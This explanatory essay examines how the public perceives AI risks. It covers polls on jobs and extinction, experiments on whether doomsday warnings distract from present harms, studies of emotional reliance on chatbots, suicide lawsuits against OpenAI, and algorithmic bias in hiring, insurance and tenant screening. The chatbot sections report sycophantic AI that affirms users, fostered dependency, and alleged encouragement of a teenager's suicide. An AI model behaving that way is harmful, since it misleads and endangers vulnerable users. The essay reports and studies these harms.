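Many of the top worries are older than chatbots. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the effects of "technology" without naming AI (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). It found that 63% were very concerned about misinformation, 54% about personal privacy, 50% about children's development and 14% about a technology causing the end of the human race. Concerns about AI follow a similar pattern, which suggests that people are extending worries they already had about the internet and social media. In the same survey, 53% said social media's effects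 on society are negative, compared with 44% for AI, although social media is much older.

These rankings fit exposure better than novelty, with two exceptions. Worry about jobs is mostly about the future, since the pollsters asked about the next ten or twenty years. Discrimination ranked 20th of YouGov's 25 concerns about technology, at 26%, although companies already use software to judge many job applicants and tenants.

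### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who worry about AI and jobs can be 79% or 27%, depending on the question.

| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 79% |
| Pew, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | AI's effect on jobs will be negative | 58% |
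| Annenberg, spring 2026 | Worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours | about 41% of those with jobs |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours | 35% of workers |
| Gallup, 2026 | Worried that technology could make their job obsolete | 27% of workers |

Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the last figure rose seven points in a year. The questions at the top of the table are about the country, and those at the bottom are about the respondent. Both sets of answers can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nearly everyone would be right to expect fewer jobs, even though most workers would keep theirs. People make the same distinction about AI in general. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 44% thought its effects on society were negative, but only 26% thought its effects on their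 own lives were.

Results also depend on which answers pollsters offer, and Roser points out that many people take a middle answer when there is one. Annenberg let people say that good and bad effects would be equal, and 23% chose that answer for jobs. Pew's 52% would probably be higher if the 37% who felt equally concerned and excited had to choose a side.

Poll results on extinction vary as widely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 about a potential threat to human survival, compared with 43% in YouGov's survey fifteen months earlier. Because both the wording and the news differed, the two figures can't show how much of the gap is a real change. Even with the higher figure, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using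 AI to harm others.

### People who use AI a lot

In YouGov's 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all adults. Annenberg found the same pattern, but only for some harms. The table shows the share who, in summer 2026, expected a negative effect, by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Effect on | Never | Once to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
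|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy AI users are much less pessimistic about AI in general than people who never use it, but they are about as pessimistic about privacy and jobs, two of the three harms that people rate worst.

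The surveys can't show why heavy users are more positive overall. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. Age doesn't explain the gap, because adults under 30 use AI more than those over 65 and are more negative about it. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, and non-users became more negative while heavy users became less negative. This would happen if people who had come to dislike AI stopped using it, but the groups are small enough that the changes could be due to chance.

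How often someone uses a chatbot is also a poor measure of their exposure to AI's harms. Someone who has never used one can still appear in a deepfake or lose an apartment because of a screening score. To find out whether people who have been harmed worry more, pollsters would have to ask people whether AI has harmed them, and many of those harmed wouldn't know.

### Where experts and the public disagree

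Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI to each rate 15 of 71 predictions about the next ten years. Scores for how likely people thought a prediction was, and how great a risk it posed to them personally, run from −100 (lowest) to +100 (highest).

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
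|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| favors certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 55 | 25 | 56 | 58 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |

Experts thought it very likely that AI would favor some groups over others, but the public leaned only slightly toward believing it. This gap is some of the best evidence that the public overlooks a present harm. The public also thought loss of control much more likely than the experts did.

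The public gave its highest risk scores to misuse by criminals, surveillance of private life and AI that determines warfare. It rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than hiring software, and less negative overall than criminal misuse. People can't have meant that last comparison literally, and many were probably expressing disbelief that AI would destroy humanity.

The experts' scores also need caution. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 predictions, so only about 25 experts rated each prediction. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, journals and conferences, mostly in Germany, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. The EPA staff who ranked environmental problems in 1987 had at least rough estimates of cancer cases to work from, whereas these experts gave opinions. They did so in 2024 or earlier, and AI has advanced so much since then that their view of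 loss of control may have changed.

The public misses some harms partly because they are hard to see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios in which it went wrong, many based on reported incidents. In one, Waso cites a nonexistent law to a homeowner in a dispute over a property line. In another, it gives a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy.

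Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often didn't know about failures that start with developers' decisions, such as improper collection or use of data. Bias in hiring software is similarly hard to notice, because rejected applicants don't see the scores other applicants received. Concern may therefore follow exposure only when people can tell what they are exposed to, as it did with PFAS.

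### The argument that doomsday talk distracts

Some critics think that warnings about extinction worsen the neglect of AI's present harms. In 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes it as adding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also called fears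 of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

All of these claims are about crowding out, where attention to one harm reduces attention to another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens in people's minds. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 American and 1,500 British.

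The study assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

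The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table compares their ratings of present harms with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
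| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column adjusts for the large number of tests the researchers ran. Five of the six changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment. The third experiment, which was larger, didn't replicate this fall, and its figures imply that any true fall there was at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

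The ratings also help explain why extinction ranks so low in the polls. Participants thought a catastrophe would have about as much impact as the present harms but was much less likely. In risk surveys from the 1970s, people rated the hazards they dreaded most as the riskiest. Extinction should score very high on dread, so doubt that it will happen seems to be keeping concern low.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction claim. Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from years of news coverage, and by 2024 the control group had probably read plenty about AI. The rating scales also let participants give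 every harm a high score, so they never had to trade concern about one harm for concern about another.

Legislators, funders and editors do have to choose which AI harms to prioritize. A committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that moves a million dollars from work on bias to work on extinction leaves less for bias, whatever the public thinks. Editors choose which stories readers see on the front page, but in the experiments the researchers chose what participants saw. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

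Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. In a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he separated the argument's claim about individual opinion from its claim about the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought the evidence had gone against both. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, groups focused on present harms and groups focused on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together. His claim about these groups is an informed judgment, and nobody has measured the effect on them the way Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect on opinion.

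The post that quotes Narayanan says his conclusion is to be expected because learning about a new danger of something doesn't usually make its other dangers seem smaller. A reader replied that this may hold only for people with a passing interest, since committed members of each camp often dismiss the other's concerns. The objection matters because committed people are the ones who advise legislators and run grant programs.

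Another reader noted that the study's conclusion covers only one direction, so talk of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. The published article doesn't address that possibility, although one group in the study read only about present harms.

### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings would make people more likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions about a set of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Unlike an ordinary poll, this method forces people to choose between messages.

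Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Extinction scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second-last among most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they want to mobilize the public to demand rules that reduce AI risks, including the risk of extinction. They advise campaigning on jobs and children because those themes attract more support. Their goal gives them a reason to find out what works, but they also wrote the messages used to test their own strategy. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower its average. For the mental health theme, a single message about an AI therapist accounted for most of the low score.

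The scores are also relative, so extinction messages could persuade many people and still come last. Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a member of Congress. In the team's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic. They argue that vivid stories of present harm can make AI a more important political issue "regardless of how common they may be." Kuran and Sunstein would call Trippenbach and colleagues availability entrepreneurs. Such a campaign could draw attention to harms that reach many people, but it would favor the harms with the most moving stories, which do not always impose the largest burden.

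Campaigners want these stories because AI ranks low as a public issue. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. Many people seem to care about AI mainly because it could worsen problems they already have.

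## Emotional reliance on chatbots

Loneliness is an old problem that AI could worsen or relieve. Chatbots answer at any hour, and some people now confide in them instead of in friends. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses "emotional reliance" to mean attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Only a very small share of users show signs of it in any given week, but ChatGPT has so many users that this can still be more than a million people.

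### How many people are exposed

OpenAI said in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site citing Bloomberg. CTV News reported that it had passed one billion only in July. The number of people may be lower, because someone with two accounts or devices can be counted twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

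People mostly use chatbots for practical things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and 24% used them daily. Only 4% had used them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, though 10% of American adults is about 27 million people.

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly. Far more of these users had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT than to apps built for companionship.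 Teenagers probably use companions more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teens had tried one.

### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures on distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations show certain warning signs. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column applies the same rates to 1.2 billion weekly users.

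| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The update assumes that the rates haven't changed since October 2025, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign.

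Rare signs are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of everybody else. It flags 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of those it flags aren't planning suicide. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The count also misses some people in danger because they never mention it.

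*Who's in Charge?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for conversations instead of users. It rates 0.076% of real chatbot conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. It found evidence that some distortion of this kind had actually happened in 0.048% of conversations.

### Why this is not a count of harm

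None of these figures shows how many people would be in distress if chatbots didn't exist. Federal health surveys find that about 1.5% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If each episode lasted five weeks, about 0.14% of adults would be in one in any given week (1.5% × 5/52), almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The match is partly luck, since five weeks is a guess, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people planning suicide would tell nobody. But it shows that a count of this size could appear even if chatbots had no effect.

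People in distress may also seek chatbots out, for example when they can't sleep and don't want to wake a friend. OpenAI's count would include their ChatGPT conversations whether the replies made things worse, helped or did nothing.

The burden therefore depends on how often a chatbot changes what happens next, which nobody knows. Suppose that, each week, the replies led one in 100,000 of those 1.8 million users to a death that would not otherwise have happened. That would be about 940 deaths a year, or little more than 0.1% of the world's more than 700,000 annual suicides, which is too few to detect in mortality statistics. Suppose the replies also prevented two deaths for every one they caused. ChatGPT would then save about 940 lives a year on balance, but 940 families would still have lost someone because of it. Those families could sue, while the people whose lives it saved would have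 no reason to, so lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes.

### What the trials found

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot and how. In a joint OpenAI and MIT study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

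On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely, but they socialized slightly less with other people. The differences between conditions were small. With time spent held constant, people using either voice were a little less lonely than people using text, and people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than people who could choose their own.

The trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because every participant used one. The slight fall in loneliness could have come from the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Their most widely applicable finding was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides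 little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendlier chatbot does more harm. They altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an open model, to control how much it acted like someone seeking a relationship, for example by joking, describing feelings or showing interest in the user's life. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and came back a month later.

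Warmer versions of the chatbot were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment grew, with people becoming sadder each week when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones.

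Dependency in this sense isn't an illness, and the warm versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being over the month. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded with repetition. People assigned to discuss emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to discuss politics. They did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit more than that the conversations harmed them directly.

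In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI for two weeks and 319 to give it up for one day, using a browser extension to block 36 AI services.

The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, overall well-being and working hours didn't change. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

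About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared, so most were not looking for company. Without AI, some of them asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. The effect did not depend on how long they normally spent with AI each day, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more.

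An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th, which few people would notice in themselves. It matters more across a population, another case of Rose's prevention paradox. If 10% of people would exceed some loneliness cutoff without AI, and AI use raised everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, about 11.9% would exceed it. Among 100 million users like those in the trial, that would be 1.9 million more very lonely people.

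That total rests on a single two-week trial whose main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, versus 14% of the other group, and such a difference can distort the results. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users probably stayed out.

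*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people on sycophantic AI, which tends to affirm whatever the user already thinks. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Most people still preferred it to other AI styles because it made them feel understood.

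By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial that small could easily miss an effect of the size Zhao and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues also list several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which about two-thirds of participants preferred an AI partner to a human one, and some got the partner they hadn't chosen. The AI was the better source of support only for people who had chosen it. Trials that assign people to chatbots at random could easily miss such a benefit. Among American adults, 8% told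 Pew that chatbots help their happiness and 5% said chatbots hurt it. For relationships, the figures were 6% and 7%. Most users reported no effect.

Longer-term evidence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so people with few friends may have turned to chatbots instead of losing friends because of them. Involvement at the first survey didn't directly predict well-being a year later, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't take the second survey.

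The trials suggest that ordinary chatbot use may slightly reduce contact with other people, while its average effect on mood is close to zero. They provide almost no evidence about suicide, because a death that occurs once in 100,000 user-weeks will rarely happen in a study of a few thousand people. That evidence has to come from individual cases or the companies' records.

### How individual deaths drew attention

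In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Another family had brought a similar suit against Character.AI in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that a week after the Raine suit, OpenAI set out safety plans for the next 120 days, including stronger protections for teenagers and sending conversations that showed acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently. In September Adam's father testified before a Senate subcommittee. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in mid-October, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates.

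No prevalence figures existed when lawmakers started to act, so the fact that a death prompted them does not show that they had ignored such figures. The MIT trial, which OpenAI had helped to run, came out five months before the lawsuit, but it reported values of 0.03 and 0.04, which were hard to turn into a headline.

The figures did make news once they were available. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* emphasized that millions of people a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. An article from the Australian Psychological Society reported the counts alongside a family's allegation that ChatGPT had guided their teenager to suicide. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. Both descriptions are accurate, since 0.15% is a small share but amounts to 1.2 million people.

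An estimate makes news once, while lawsuits bring new coverage each time another plaintiff comes forward. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered a mother's suit over her daughter's death. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reported a further suit in June 2026. In October, a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents such families, opened with a parent's words about a lost child, "I can no longer talk to mine," and announced three suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

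State governments joined in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Many of the states' accusations resembled those they had made against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had settled in August. Part of this attention therefore comes from an older worry about teenagers and social media, and chatbots would probably have drawn it even without the deaths.

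People tend to give more help to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one named girl but won't pay slightly higher taxes to prevent deaths among people they can't identify. Chatbots also keep transcripts, so a family can read what one told their child. The lead and PFAS cases lacked such a record, and parents in the leaded gasoline years had no comparable evidence of what the fuel had done to their own child.

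Novelty matters here too. Newspapers usually give suicide little coverage relative to the number of people it kills, but the suicides in these lawsuits became national news because a new kind of machine was involved. Such a death also has high signal value because it suggests that the same failure could recur in many other conversations, which is a sound inference when one product serves a billion people.

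### Neglected, or noticed quickly?

Suicides linked to chatbots drew attention quickly compared with earlier hazards. A father testified about one in the Senate less than three years after ChatGPT came out, whereas PFAS took about half a century to get wide attention.

The attention also seems to have changed the product. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. On a set of conversations about suicide chosen to be difficult, 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, up from 77%. OpenAI set the standards and measured the results itself, and the clinicians it hired to judge replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But the company also added emotional reliance, a broader problem than the crises in the lawsuits, to the standard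 tests it runs before releasing a model.

Loneliness from everyday chatbot use, if it is real, fits the claim of neglect better. People tell pollsters that they worry about losing face-to-face contact, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother has no grounds to sue. The participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues used AI for work, so OpenAI's detectors, which look for signs of crisis or unusual attachment, would miss most of them.

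## Automated screening of job applicants, tenants and patients

Job applicants scored by software usually get a form email or no reply, and may never learn that they were scored. A family suing over a chatbot, by contrast, can show the court a transcript. Of the ways people now encounter AI, automated screening is the most like exposure to an invisible chemical, because it reaches a large share of job seekers and its effect on any one application is too small to notice.

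### How the software sorts people

The simplest screening software applies fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a work permit. Other programs compare a résumé with the job posting and score the match. Vendors train some programs on data about people the employer has already hired, and these programs score applicants by how closely they resemble those employees. If past hiring favored one group, the program can learn to favor traits common in that group, even if its data doesn't include race or sex.

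The employer then sets a cutoff or gives recruiters a list ranked by score. Suppose 2,400 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 100 applications. The person ranked 101st has no more chance than someone the software rejected, even though nobody decided to turn them down. Discrimination in a ranking is also harder to detect than in an advertisement that tells women not to apply. If the software ranks women slightly below equally qualified men, some women still appear near the top, so only someone with the whole list can see the difference.

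Software can also affect hiring before anyone applies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites research in which fewer women than men saw advertisements for careers in science and technology, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. A woman who never saw the advertisement won't appear in the employer's records.

### A small bias, repeated

Suppose two equally qualified people each apply for 30 jobs. The first has a 5% chance of an offer each time. The software ranks the second slightly lower, which cuts the chance to 4%. The chance of finishing with no offer is:

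- First applicant: 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%
- Second applicant: 0.96³⁰ ≈ 29%

Of 100 people like the second applicant, 29 end up without a job, and 21 of them would have had none anyway. None of the 29 can tell whether they are among the eight who would have got a job without the bias. An investigator would need roughly 6,700 applications from each group to detect the difference reliably.

This bias would also pass the usual American test. Under federal guidelines, a group's selection rate raises concern when it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, and 4% is exactly four-fifths of 5%.

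The example assumes that each employer decides independently. If many employers buy similar software, it can rank the same person low at each of them.

### How many people it reaches

Workday, which sells personnel software to many large companies, handled more than 356 million job applications in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers that year. Plaintiffs suing the company took these figures from a Workday witness, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Each customer chooses whether to turn on Workday's AI features, so they did not score all of those applications. Workday says 112 of the roughly 600 employers the plaintiffs described applying to had turned them on. If the same share held for all applications, the software would have scored about 65 million in a year, but employers that use these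 features may receive more or fewer applications than the rest.

Over 90% of American employers are often said to use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. That figure comes from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, and it includes ordinary applicant-tracking software as well as AI.

Good counts of people screened by software are scarcer for renting and insurance. About 45 million American households rent, and landlords commonly buy screening reports on applicants. Medicare Advantage plans are a privately run alternative to the government's own health coverage for older people. In 2023, the insurers that run them received nearly 50 million requests to approve care and denied 3.2 million, according to the health research group KFF, but nobody knows how many of those denials software influenced.

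### An audit of four million applications

The best evidence on hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the games of at least 50 current employees. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. It did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

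In an earlier analysis, pymetrics staff pooled all the jobs and found no gap between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. When they tested each job separately, they found gaps that met the guidelines' threshold for adverse impact.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
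|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate relative to white applicants, all jobs pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Jobs with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the most recommended group's rate had applied | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row works out to about 7 in every 100 applications from Black applicants and 4 in every 100 from Asian applicants. The software did not use race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model. Pooling the results across jobs hid the gaps in some of them.

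The same people also kept failing. Of those who applied to four jobs, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failing, the figure would be about 3%. This was partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor session counted against them repeatedly. These people were still suitable for some jobs. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52.

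Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation, but it doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The study had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. About 60% of applicants gave no race, so the study probably missed some affected jobs. It also covers only one vendor's games, and results for software that reads résumés could be better or worse.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading lawsuit began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that employers rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. The judge dismissed his first complaint and later threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but she let him argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

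In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 across the country to join an age-discrimination claim (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*). In June 2026 she let the claims under California law proceed (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). On September 14 the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

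Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

To belong to the group bringing the age claim, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI. The company argues that "there is no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It may well be right, since most of the employers they applied to had not turned the AI features on, and a quick rejection can also come from a fixed rule rather than AI. But applicants can't see which features an employer uses, so few of them could have produced such evidence. The data the plaintiffs obtained also doesn't record ages, and their own expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused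 the rejections.

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that it doesn't train them to use or identify race, age or disability. The second point doesn't settle the case, because the pymetrics models didn't use race either.

### Patients and tenants

Patients at least know when an insurer has refused to pay. In a case that began in November 2023, families of patients accuse UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of using a program called nH Predict to cut off coverage. The program estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The company's Optum division says it doesn't use the program to decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

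Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let the contract claims proceed. Those depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that the program was inaccurate.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment and how much money it was expected to save, but not the source code or underlying data (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict. The timing suggests that the program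 contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The plaintiffs must ask for class status by December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial about a year later.

KFF found that patients appealed only about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the denials that weren't appealed may have been wrong less often.

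Renters have won more than job applicants or patients. A landlord's agent turned down Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher, and told her that a screening service was responsible. Because she knew this, she could join a lawsuit against the company, SafeRent. It settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers. A judge approved the settlement in November 2024.

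### Why few people complain

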